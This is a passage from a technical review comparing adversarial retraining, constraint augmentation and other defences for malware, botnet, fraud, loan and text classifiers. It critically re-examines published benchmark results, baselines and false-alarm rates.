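Retraining is also convenient because it works with any model a developer can train again. A researcher who wants to test a new defence on constrained data already needs an attack that produces feasible examples. Running that attack on the training set provides the baseline with little extra work. If the new defence can't beat retraining, a developer has no reason to adopt something more complicated.

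Using the same attack for training and testing gives retraining an advantage. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared four defences on 398 Android apps. Two, an ensemble of networks and distillation (training a second network on the first one's outputs), missed all the malware under several attacks. A third, which ignored a random set of features, missed 85.6% of the malware even without an attack.

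Adversarial training was the only defence that helped substantially. The network trained on the fixed-rounding attack let through 7.8% of malware altered by that attack, compared with 100% for the undefended network. It let through 27.5% under the attack by Grosse and colleagues, and still 100% under an attack that switches off the features most typical of malware. Podschwadt and Takabi consider this last attack less realistic because removing features can break the program. The test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, so each one accounts for about two percentage points.

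### Retraining against added constraints

Simonetto and colleagues compared retraining with a defence of their own, constraint augmentation, which gives the attacker more rules to satisfy. They take two important mutable features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, whose averages in the training data are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and add a new column

$$f_e = (x_1 \geq m_1) \oplus (x_2 \geq m_2).$$

The symbol ⊕ is "exclusive or" (XOR), so the column contains 1 if exactly one of the two features is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 75,000. If a borrower earns 60,000 and asks for 16,000, the column contains 1. An attacker who lowers the amount to 14,000 must also change the column to 0, or the record becomes infeasible. Gradients don't help the attacker make this change, because the column stays constant until a feature crosses its average.

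The rule for choosing pairs keeps the number of new columns below a quarter of the number of original features. This allows all ten pairs of five features for the loans and all 171 pairs of 19 features for the botnet traffic. Without an attack, models trained on the extended records performed about as well as those trained on the original records.

To compare C-PGD and MoEvA2 as sources of training examples, the researchers retrained the loan network only on examples from loans where both attacks had succeeded, so both versions learned from the same originals and the same number of examples. To test retraining combined with constraint augmentation, they retrained the networks with and without the new columns on 94,000 MoEvA2 examples each, about three times as many as in the first comparison. The augmented network would otherwise have had fewer examples to learn from, because it was harder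 to attack.

The attacker knew about the new columns and their rules, so secrecy could not have helped constraint augmentation. The test budget was also four times the training budget, to check whether retraining protects against larger changes than those used in training.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the neural networks. A dash means Simonetto and colleagues did not report a result.

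| Defence | LCLD: C-PGD | LCLD: MoEvA2 | CTU-13: MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 97.48 | 100 |
| Retraining on C-PGD examples | 8.78 | 94.90 | – |
| Retraining on MoEvA2 examples | 2.70 | 85.20 | 0.8 |
| Constraint augmentation | 0 | 80.43 | 0 |
| Retraining on the larger MoEvA2 set | – | 82.00 | – |
| Augmentation and the larger MoEvA2 set | – | 77.43 | – |

Each defence alone stops nearly every attack on the botnet traffic, so it is hard to tell from that test which is better. On the loans, constraint augmentation is 4.8 points ahead of retraining on the smaller set, but only 1.6 points ahead of retraining on the larger one. With 4,000 loans in the test, 1.6 points is about 63 loans, and another training run might reverse the order. Combining the two defences works better than using either alone, but more than three-quarters of the attacks still succeed.

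Both defences also slow the attack down. MoEvA2 needed 12 generations to reach a success rate of 84% against the undefended loan network and about 100 against the defended ones. Each attempt therefore takes more computation, but this may not deter an attacker who can let the search run longer.

The random forests give a less consistent picture. These are MoEvA2's success rates, again in percent:

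| Defence | LCLD | CTU-13 | Malware | URL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.51 | 5.41 | 39.30 | 31.89 |
| Retraining | 3.90 | 4.67 | 37.69 | 22.14 |
| Constraint augmentation | 19.73 | 6.63 | 28.52 | 20.99 |
| Both | 0.77 | 4.67 | 28.98 | 15.94 |

Retraining is far better on the loans, and the two defences are nearly equal on web addresses. Constraint augmentation is clearly better on malware, where retraining stops only about 20 more of the 1,308 attacks than the undefended model does. On CTU-13, the differences amount to a handful of the 389 botnet records, so the apparent harm from constraint augmentation may be due to chance. Testing only the loan forest or only the malware forest would have led to opposite conclusions about which defence is better.

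Simonetto and colleagues don't explain why retraining did so little for malware. The small training budget may have produced few useful examples. A program with 24,222 features may also leave the attacker many other ways to evade detection once retraining has blocked one.

The way a test measures distance could also favour constraint augmentation. If the new columns count towards the distance like any others, changing even one would exceed the loan budget of 0.2, as with one-hot categories. Each of the five loan features appears in four pairs, so moving only one feature across its average changes four columns, which is an L2 distance of at least 2. To stay within the budget, the attacker would have to keep all five features on their original sides of their averages or move all five across.

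The same is true of the botnet traffic. Moving one of the 19 features across its average changes 18 columns, so the distance is at least √18, or about 4.24, which is more than the budget of 4.

In a deployed system, the lender's software would calculate these columns from the application, so a real applicant could change them without any extra effort. A fairer test would exclude them from the distance and recompute them after every step of the attack, as CAPGD's repair operator recomputes the instalment. Under that test, constraint augmentation might lose some of its advantage.

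### How a weak baseline flatters a new defence

In the loan results, the gain from constraint augmentation also depends on the baseline. The MoEvA2 attack succeeds on 80.43% of the loans when the model is defended with constraint augmentation. That rate is 14.5 percentage points lower than with retraining on C-PGD examples, 4.8 points lower than with retraining on the same number of MoEvA2 examples, and 1.6 points lower than with retraining on three times as many. All three baselines are adversarial retraining, so a researcher could truthfully report any of these gains as the improvement over it.

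A stronger baseline than any of these is possible. The retrained model was tested on changes four times as large as those it had trained on, while constraint augmentation has no training budget to exceed. Using the same test budget for both defences is fair, but the comparison should also try larger training budgets for retraining and further rounds of attack and retraining. Either change might have put retraining ahead on the loan network, though too large a training budget could also reduce its clean accuracy.

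Image research gives a rough idea of how much robustness can be lost by training on a fixed set of adversarial examples instead of generating new ones throughout training. One of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined generated adversarial examples from one network and added them to the training data of a second. The second network was 16% accurate under attack, compared with over 70% for adversarial training at the same budget. This isn't a clean test of retraining, because the second network also trained on fresh examples from a weak single-step attack and had an extra term in its loss. But the gap shows that it would be misleading to use results from a fixed set of examples as a substitute for results from adversarial training.

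A weak attack can even make the worse of two defences look better. Thermometer encoding, another of the nine, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that a gradient can't pass through. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under an attack they had designed for it. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%, so the encoding seemed to add 30 points. Athalye and colleagues then used a smooth approximation to get a gradient through the encoding, and the combination's accuracy fell to 30%, below that of adversarial training alone. It did worse because the network had trained against an attack that missed its weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same problem in several of the thirteen defences they tested.

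The baseline's other settings need as much tuning as those of the new defence. Bostani and colleagues used JSMA, an attack that changes one feature at a time, to harden 20 neural networks for Android malware detection, each with a different training budget. Against the PK-Greedy attack, 12 of the 20 had a relative gain above 50% on one set of features. A researcher who tried only one budget could easily have ended up with one of the eight weaker networks.

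The best attack to use for training isn't obvious in advance. Bostani and colleagues compared 240 models hardened using JSMA with matching models hardened using PGD, and the JSMA models were more robust to realistic attacks in exactly half of the cases. Training on more adversarial examples often made neural networks more robust. It also made a linear detector more robust, but much worse at classifying unaltered apps. A comparison should therefore tune both defences with the same number of trials, using data outside the final test, and report how both perform on unaltered data.

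### Published malware defences, tested again

Bostani and colleagues argue that much of the malware literature has this problem. Most of the studies they review use basic retraining, and many were written mainly to introduce a new attack, so the researchers had little reason to optimise the defence. The researchers also tend to harden only one kind of classifier, usually a neural network.

They also criticise the test attacks. Some studies add entries to an Android app's manifest (the file that declares its components and permissions), and others append bytes to parts of a Windows program that never run. Preprocessing may remove both kinds of change before classification, so a hardened model may appear to resist attacks that a simple filter would have stopped anyway.

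In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) retested several published defences for Android malware with a stronger attack, σ-binary. It uses gradients to look for a small set of feature changes that fools the detector. To turn the resulting fractions into zeros and ones, it sorts the changes by size, applies them in full one at a time, and stops as soon as the detector classifies the app as benign. Older rounding methods treat every feature alike, and many attacks that succeed before rounding fail afterwards.

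The most elaborate defence tested, PAD-SMA, combines a malware detector with a second network that flags suspicious inputs, and trains both on a mixture of attacks. In an earlier evaluation, fewer than 16.55% of attacks succeeded against it, even with no limit on the number of changes, but σ-binary attacks later succeeded 94.56% of the time.

The table compares it with simpler defences. The middle columns give the percentage of malware that escaped detection within a given number of feature changes, and the last column gives the percentage of benign apps wrongly flagged when there was no attack.

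| Defence | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 3.13 |
| Second network, no adversarial training (ICNN) | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 10.63 |
| Adversarial training, random rounding | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 6.45 |
| Adversarial training, mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 9.61 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 10.43 |

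ICNN uses the same kind of second network as PAD-SMA but no adversarial training, and it is as easy to evade as the undefended detector. Adversarial training alone, with a good mixture of attacks, beats PAD-SMA when the attacker is limited to 10 or 50 changes and is only slightly worse when there is no limit. If the attacker doesn't know about the second network, it does help, and only 3.32% of attacks on PAD-SMA succeed, but relying on that secrecy is risky.

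Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered feature vectors and did not build working apps, so these success rates may overstate the danger from real malware. But the limitation affects every row, so the comparison still suggests that most of PAD-SMA's robustness comes from the baseline method inside it.

### When another baseline is fairer

A defence like PAD-SMA should be compared with more than one round of retraining. If the new method generates fresh adversarial examples during training, the baseline should too, using the same attack and similar computation. If it adds a component to an adversarially trained model, the most informative baseline is the same model without that component. Athalye and colleagues made this comparison for PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, and found that it added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

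Comparing defences on equal numbers of examples can also be unfair when the attack takes a lot of computation. Retraining may spend days generating a few thousand altered programs, while a new defence that needs no adversarial examples has that time to spare. A developer choosing between them would want to know which gives more robustness for the same total computation. Equal numbers are more useful for finding out which attack produces better training examples, as in the comparison of C-PGD with MoEvA2.

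For tree ensembles, a robust splitting rule such as GROOT is often a stronger baseline than adversarial retraining. It trains in seconds and needs no attack. Retraining also made one of Rajhans and Khawarev's random forests slightly easier to fool. For a defence with a mathematical guarantee, a retrained model is only a partial comparison, because the retrained model's measured robust accuracy could fall if someone finds a better attack. The comparison should therefore also include other methods with guarantees.

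Sometimes the right baseline is the undefended model with a different threshold. AT-MaxMA wrongly flags 9.61% of benign apps, about three times as many as the undefended detector. Lowering the undefended detector's threshold until it wrongly flags the same share would also make it harder to evade, without retraining. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not include this comparison, so some of the gain in their table may come from flagging more apps. A similar problem arises when a system sends suspicious cases to a human analyst. PAD-SMA sets aside 4.56% of the unaltered test apps when used this way, so any defence compared with it should be allowed to set aside as many.

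## Measured gains on tabular data

Adversarial hardening has produced some very large gains on tabular data. In one credit-scoring experiment, it raised the share of bad loans that a network caught under attack from zero to 63%. In other experiments, it achieved nothing or made the network useless. Nearly all of this evidence comes from continuous adversarial training, so a single round of retraining would probably achieve less.

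### Five network designs on four datasets

*Tabular Bench* is the largest comparison. Simonetto and colleagues trained five designs with and without adversarial training, and with and without synthetic data, and attacked more than 200 networks with CAA. The attack had an L2 budget of 0.5, 10 gradient steps and 100 generations of search. Their *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports the same scores for the networks trained without synthetic data. The team used continuous adversarial training with examples from PGD.

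The table gives robust accuracy in percent, first after ordinary training and then after adversarial training.

| Network | LCLD (loans) | URL (phishing) | WiDS (intensive care) | CTU-13 (botnets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 94.0 → 97.1 |
| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 |
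| STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 95.3 → 95.1 |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 0.2 |

*Tabular Bench* states that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in all cases, but STG lost 41.5 points on the loans and 18.6 on the intensive-care records. The intensive-care loss looks smaller in the paper's main table, which gives STG's starting score as 50.3%. The appendix and the other paper both give 63.8%, so 50.3% is probably a copying error.

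Some networks had little room to improve. TabTransformer detected 95.3% of the botnet records with or without an attack, and all five designs scored at least 93% on the malware data before hardening.

Simonetto and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds, but the clean scores didn't vary between seeds. They seem to have trained each network once and attacked it five times, so it's unclear how much these gains would change if they retrained the networks.

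### False alarms and collapsed networks

These scores cover only the class under attack, so a network can raise them by flagging more of everything. The appendix of *Tabular Bench* also reports precision, which makes it possible to work out the share of harmless records that each network wrongly flags when there is no attack:

| Network | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 38 → 45 | 6 → 8 | 19 → 20 |
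| RLN | 37 → 39 | 6 → 9 | 20 → 21 |
| VIME | 36 → 35 | 7 → 8 | 17 → 17 |
| STG | 36 → 6 | 9 → 22 | 22 → 10 |
| TabNet | 35 → 0 | 5 → 59 | 23 → 98 |

On CTU-13, VIME improved from 40.8% to 94.0% with almost no increase in false alarms, which stayed below 0.2% for every network. RLN's gain on the loan data is nearly as good, with false alarms rising by only two percentage points.

TabNet's gain of 80.8 points on web addresses is the largest in the comparison, but the hardened network flags 59% of legitimate addresses. On the intensive-care data, the hardened TabNet predicts death for 98% of the patients who survived. Neither network would be useful, although both look successful in the first table.

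STG's loss of robust accuracy on the loans is the same problem in reverse. Most of the loss came from the network flagging far fewer loans after adversarial training. Even without an attack, it caught only 15.6% of the bad loans, down from 66.4%. Its accuracy on all loans rose from 64.6% to 78.8%, because most loans are good. Of the bad loans that the network caught, the attack got 19% past it before adversarial training and 22% afterwards, so the network became only slightly easier to fool.

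TabNet's collapse on botnet traffic also looks like a problem with the decision threshold. The hardened network detects 0.2% of botnet records, but its ROC AUC, the probability that it scores a random botnet record above a random ordinary one, is 0.978, compared with 0.996 before hardening. Because the network still ranks the records well, lowering the threshold should restore most of its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy at that threshold is unknown.

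Simonetto and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapses with synthetic loans. They compared loans from a generator that led to a collapse with loans from one that did not, and found no difference that would explain it. A classifier they trained to distinguish the two sets of loans did no better than chance.

Of the 14 TabNet versions trained on the loan data, 13 either caught less than 14% of the bad loans or flagged every loan. Six of those 13 were trained on synthetic loans without any adversarial examples, so adversarial examples can't fully explain these results. TabNet, or the way the researchers trained it, seems unstable on this dataset.

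These errors also affect rankings. In June 2024, the benchmark's public leaderboard ranked models by robust accuracy. The top STG network for botnet traffic scored 98.3%, but only 1.3% of its alarms were correct. The undefended STG network scored 95.3%, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct.

### Synthetic data and stronger attacks

*Tabular Bench* also tests whether synthetic records make adversarial training more effective. Simonetto and colleagues used five generators and Cutmix, which combines half the features of one record with half those of another from the same class. They paired each batch of real records with a synthetic batch of the same size and attacked half of each.

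The next table shows the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on the loans, with false alarms in brackets. TVAE generates records by learning to compress and reconstruct real ones. CTGAN trains one network to generate records and another to distinguish them from real ones.

| Network | No synthetic data | With TVAE | With CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.3 (45) | 66.5 (40) | 78.5 (54) |
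| RLN | 63.0 (39) | 64.3 (38) | 54.3 (46) |
| VIME | 10.4 (35) | 66.1 (39) | 76.8 (53) |
| STG | 12.1 (6) | 67.8 (39) | 81.2 (58) |

TVAE turns failure into clear success for VIME and STG, and their false alarm rates are only about three points higher than after ordinary training. CTGAN gives three of the four networks higher robust accuracy, but more than half of good borrowers are then flagged. A lender would probably prefer the TVAE versions.

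Without adversarial training, synthetic data didn't help on the loans. TabTransformer stayed between 4.8% and 10.1% with every generator, and RLN never exceeded 0.5%. On web addresses, synthetic data alone sometimes worked. With a generator called GOGGLE, TabNet reached 89.6% and flagged 23% of legitimate addresses, far fewer than the 59% it flagged after adversarial training. But GOGGLE alone made TabTransformer and RLN easier to fool.

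In 16 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, at least one kind of synthetic data beat adversarial training alone. Cutmix was the best choice in seven, more often than any generator. However, picking the best of six options by robust accuracy favours networks that flag too much, so some of these wins may not be real improvements.

Synthetic data also helped against larger changes to web addresses. As the attack budget grew, the best networks of every design except STG stayed more robust with synthetic data and adversarial training than with adversarial training alone.

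Longer attacks matter most for the botnet results. Simonetto and colleagues found that doubling the search from 100 to 200 generations cut the undefended RLN network's accuracy on CTU-13 from 94.0% to below 40%. The three-point gain in the first table therefore understates how much protection RLN needed. A fair estimate of the gain from hardening would require running the longer search on both the undefended and the hardened network.

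### Card fraud and loan default

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues tested hardening on one loan dataset and three card-fraud datasets. They added CAPGD examples to the training of a small neural network, using the same L∞ budget of 0.1 as in the test. They call this adversarial training, though they don't say how often they regenerated the examples.

The study compared adversarial retraining with clipping extreme values and with an ensemble of the neural network, boosted trees and logistic regression. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, averaged over three training runs. The attack satisfied the constraints and changed only the features listed as mutable, except on CCFD, which has anonymised features and no written constraints.

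| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The loan result is the most convincing. Under attack, the undefended network produced the worst possible ranking, while the hardened network ranked loans about as well as the undefended one did without an attack. The variation between training runs was only 0.004.

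On IEEE-CIS, the attack lowered PR-AUC by 0.021, and adversarial training then raised it by 0.041. At least 0.020 of this gain must come from something other than undoing the attack's damage, such as better ranking of unaltered transactions or chance. The standard deviations were 0.033 and 0.023, so chance is a real possibility. The gain on Sparkov was larger, but one of its standard deviations was 0.052.

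The CCFD results are weak evidence either way. Zeng and colleagues sampled a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that sample, so the test set has only about ten fraudulent transactions.

Clipping fails because the attack moves each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so most altered values stay well inside the three-deviation limit. Clipping also discards information about extreme values, which may be why it did so badly on Sparkov, where an unusually large payment could indicate fraud.

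The ensemble's score of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is slightly worse than the 0.035 expected from a random ranking. The same attack hardly affected the neural network, so the trees and the logistic regression may depend more on features that the fraudster can change. Zeng and colleagues don't test this explanation. They advise treating the ensemble as a different model for comparison, not as a defence of the neural network.

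All of these tests used ten attack steps and tested the hardened network against the same kind of attack, at the same budget, that it had trained on. These conditions favour adversarial training. A longer attack, or a search such as MoEvA2, might reduce the gains.

### Attackers who count the cost

Kireev and colleagues also used continuous adversarial training, applying their limits on the attacker's spending. They trained TabNet either with the same limit for every record or with a limit based on the attacker's potential profit from each record.

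The first method kept attackers from making a profit unless they spent more than the defender had assumed. But an attacker with a budget of 1,000 could still make high profits against a network trained for a budget of 10.

The first method could also backfire. On HomeCredit, a dataset of about 300,000 home-loan applicants, one network trained with a fixed budget let attackers earn more than the undefended network did. A fixed budget gives a small loan as much protection as a large one, though an attacker gains far more from the large one.

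Profit-based training handled this better. On HomeCredit, training against attackers who wanted a profit of at least 1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. On IEEE-CIS, attackers could succeed only if they accepted less profit than the training had assumed. Profit-based training also gave some protection against attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the attacker's aims are unknown.

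### Features a network uses and features it needs

The overlap between mutable and predictive features helps explain the gains that Zeng and colleagues measured. Hardening had much more to fix on the loan data, where the overlap is large, than on IEEE-CIS, where it is small.

The overlap also depends on which changes the tester allows the attacker to make. On the same dataset, the successful attacks by Kireev and colleagues changed only the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device. FraudBench's budget rules out such category changes, so the small gain there may be due more to the attack than to the data.

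A network may also use mutable features that it doesn't need. Kireev and colleagues measured this by replacing every mutable feature with zero, in both training and testing. The resulting model is immune to their attacks because the attacker has nothing left to change. The table shows how much accuracy the model loses.

| Dataset | All features | Mutable features removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
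| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

TwitterBot contains about 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots. The attacker can buy older accounts, likes and retweets, but the detector works almost equally well without those features, so removing them is better than adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues didn't test their defence on this dataset. On HomeCredit, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, and a model without them is only slightly better than guessing. Adversarial training is most useful there, because it can keep some of the information in those features while making them harder to exploit.

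A hardened model should be more accurate than one trained without the mutable features, since that model is already immune to attack. On IEEE-CIS, training for a budget of 30 reduced accuracy so much that removing the three mutable features would have been better.

RLN probably gained so much on LCLD because, before hardening, it relied on mutable features that it didn't need. The attack initially succeeded on every bad loan that the network had caught, but after hardening it succeeded on about 9%. The ROC AUC on unaltered loans fell only from 0.719 to 0.716, so the network could evidently rank loans almost as well while relying much less on whatever the attacker had exploited.

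But the data don't explain everything, because VIME was trained on the same loans and reached only 10.4%. Adding synthetic data from TVAE raised that to 66.1%. VIME could therefore be both useful and fairly robust with these loan features, but adversarial training alone didn't make it so. When adversarial training yields a small gain, better training may still make the model much more robust.

### Tree ensembles

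Zeng and colleagues attacked their boosted trees but didn't harden them. Without constraints, Square Attack changed an average of 290 of the trees' decisions on the loan data, compared with 2,797 for the neural network. On IEEE-CIS, the numbers were 109 and 192. Boosted trees may therefore have less to gain from hardening, at least under this attack.

The trees looked less robust under a second attack, HopSkipJump, which cut their PR-AUC on CCFD to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack. HopSkipJump normally searches for the smallest change that alters a decision, so some of its changes may have exceeded Square Attack's budget. Even so, Square Attack alone is weak evidence that the trees need no hardening.

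A developer who hardens trees can use a robust splitting rule such as GROOT. Kireev and colleagues point out that these methods assume a separate limit on each feature. Training is fast because the algorithm can consider one feature at a time, but separate limits can't represent a fraudster with $50 to spend across all features, who may have to choose between changing the card and changing the device.

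Limits set separately for each feature also ignore relations between features, such as the instalment formula. If a developer proves that a forest resists every change within those limits, the proof covers feasible changes too, so the forest is at least as robust as the proof shows. However, the developer may have given up some accuracy to protect against records that couldn't exist.

### Foundation models for tables

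Tabular foundation models such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL are large networks that learned general patterns from synthetic tables. A developer gives the model a set of labelled records, called the context, and a new record to classify. The model uses the context to predict the new record's class without changing its weights, so it doesn't need training on the developer's own data.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL with CAA on loans, web addresses and intensive-care records. The attacker knew the models' weights and context. On the loans, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for an undefended STG network.

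The paper compares two ways to harden these models. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights, and helped little. Adversarial in-context learning keeps the weights θ fixed and changes the records in the context C:

$$\min_{C}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(h(x+\delta \mid C,\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here h is the model's prediction given the context, and S is again the set of permitted changes. In practice, the method gradually replaces context records with adversarial versions. It resembles adversarial retraining, except that the developer updates the context instead of retraining the model.

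On the loans, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. The defence used a budget of 0.3 and the attack used 0.5, a harder test than the one in FraudBench. Accuracy again covers only the positive class, so false alarms could account for part of the gain.

The paper compares this result with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG network, probably the version trained with CTGAN data, which flags 58% of good borrowers. STG's 67.8% with TVAE data is a fairer comparison, though still well above 41.2%.

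Size limits also restrict where this defence can be used. The models accept at most 500 features, which rules out the botnet and malware datasets. In these experiments, the context could hold only about 10,000 records, so a lender with a million past loans would have to choose a small sample, and every adversarial record in it would take the place of a genuine one.

Foundation models can also help attackers. Someone with a small sample of similar data can use one as a stand-in for a bank's model, attack it, and send the resulting records to the bank. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, such attacks transferred to random forests and boosted trees, and to a lesser extent to neural networks. A hardened model therefore needs testing against examples made on a foundation model, as well as against attacks on its own gradients.

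Attackers can also target the context itself. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines attackers who tamper with it, including one who only chooses which genuine, correctly labelled records to include. Checking each record for validity would not reveal this attack, so a developer who hardens a model through its context also has to control who selects the records.

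## Whether the training examples must be realistic

Attacks that produce working programs can be up to 22,650 times slower than PGD, so developers would rather harden their models with faster attacks that ignore the domain constraints. They have good reason to hope this works, because constraints only reduce an attacker's options. A model that withstands every change within a budget also withstands the feasible ones.

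This argument has two weak points. A realistic attack may change a record more than the training budget allows, because real objects rarely change in tiny steps. Developers also can't train on every change within the budget, only on those the training attack finds. If a low-compute attack and a realistic one find different weaknesses, fixing the first set may leave the second open. Training on impossible records can also reduce accuracy, as in the linear example.

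### Three kinds of data, three answers

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the idea on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. In each case they hardened one copy of a model with examples from an unrealistic attack that takes little compute, and another copy with the same number of examples from a realistic attack. They then ran the realistic attack against both copies.

The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news stories. DeepWordBug, the attack that needs less compute, might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while TextFooler, the realistic attack, might produce "faintly executed comedy". To check this difference in realism, the experimenters ran the successful examples through a proofreading tool, which filtered out 87.4% of the misspelled texts but only 7.31% of those with synonyms.

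Each model trained for one epoch on ordinary text and four on adversarial examples. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. PWWS is another synonym attack, used only for testing.

| Dataset | Test attack | Undefended | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
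| Tweet Offensive | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |

Training on misspellings always helped, but it gave only 12% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms gave. Neither kind of training made the models safe, since even the best model got more than half of the attacked texts wrong.

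Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained on misspellings for 20 epochs instead of five, using about four times as many examples. Generating that many misspellings takes roughly as long as generating the original number of examples with TextFooler. Even with this similar amount of computation, training on misspellings didn't catch up with training on synonyms.

Botnet traffic gave the opposite result. The researchers trained some networks on PGD examples, all of which broke the constraints, and others on FENCE examples, all of which satisfied them. Both attacks had an L2 budget of 12. The table shows robust accuracy against FENCE, with the ROC AUC on unaltered traffic in brackets, both in percent.

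| Botnet | Undefended | Trained on PGD | Trained on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0 (97.54) | 100 (97.30) | 100 (96.61) |
| Rbot | 84.85 (63.52) | 100 (63.52) | 100 (59.64) |
| Virut | 70.84 (79.96) | 100 (78.75) | 100 (71.91) |

Training on the impossible records protected the networks completely and harmed clean performance less than training on the feasible ones. Neris is the most convincing case, because its undefended network was accurate but completely vulnerable. The Rbot network was a poor detector even before retraining. ROC AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a network raises at its actual threshold, so some of the perfect scores could come from networks that flag more traffic.

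Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained a random forest malware detector on altered versions of 1,500 malicious files. They then tested it against AIMED, an attack that produces working files.

| Retrained on | Examples that satisfy the written constraints | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 75.75% |
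| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

The test used about 1,069 files, so the gain from PGD amounts to about six files. Raising the number of examples that took little compute to generate from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. MoEvA2's examples didn't help even though they satisfied every written constraint.

However, the only forest that improved was trained and tested on the same attack, AIMED. AIMED changed 266 of the 24,222 features in every example, so the forest may have learned to recognise AIMED's typical changes. Testing it on a second realistic malware attack, as the text experiment did with PWWS, would have shown whether the forest had become harder to fool in general.

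### Direction, size and features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these results by comparing the changes the attacks make. They argue that unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, help if they alter the same features as realistic ones and move records in the same direction by a similar distance.

They measure direction with cosine similarity. If a cheap attack makes the change $\delta_c$ and a realistic attack makes the change $\delta_r$ to the same record, their similarity is

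$$\cos(\delta_c,\delta_r)=\frac{\delta_c\cdot\delta_r}{\lVert\delta_c\rVert\,\lVert\delta_r\rVert}.$$

This is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For size, they use a ratio that they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert x-x^{nn}\rVert}.$$

Here $x^{nn}$ is the nearest genuine record that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means the attack moved the record a distance equal to its original distance from that neighbour.

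| Data | Cheap attack | Cosine similarity to the realistic attack | Aggressiveness: cheap | Aggressiveness: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Tweets | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

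The explanation is most persuasive for botnet traffic. For Neris, the cosine similarity between PGD's and FENCE's changes was 0.88 because both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The similarity could have been much lower, since PGD changed all 432 mutable features and FENCE changed only a few. If PGD had changed them all equally and FENCE had changed only one, it would have been $1/\sqrt{432}$, or about 0.05. PGD's changes to other features broke the constraints, but they didn't stop the network from learning to rely less on the port 443 feature.

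FENCE moved the Neris records about four times as far as PGD did (0.49 against 0.12), although Dyrmishi and colleagues call the two attacks similarly aggressive because the distances differ by only 0.37. PGD's changes were small because the researchers stopped the attack as soon as it fooled the network. Training on PGD's examples still gave full protection, so unrealistic changes don't need to be as large as realistic ones, at least when both depend on the same feature.

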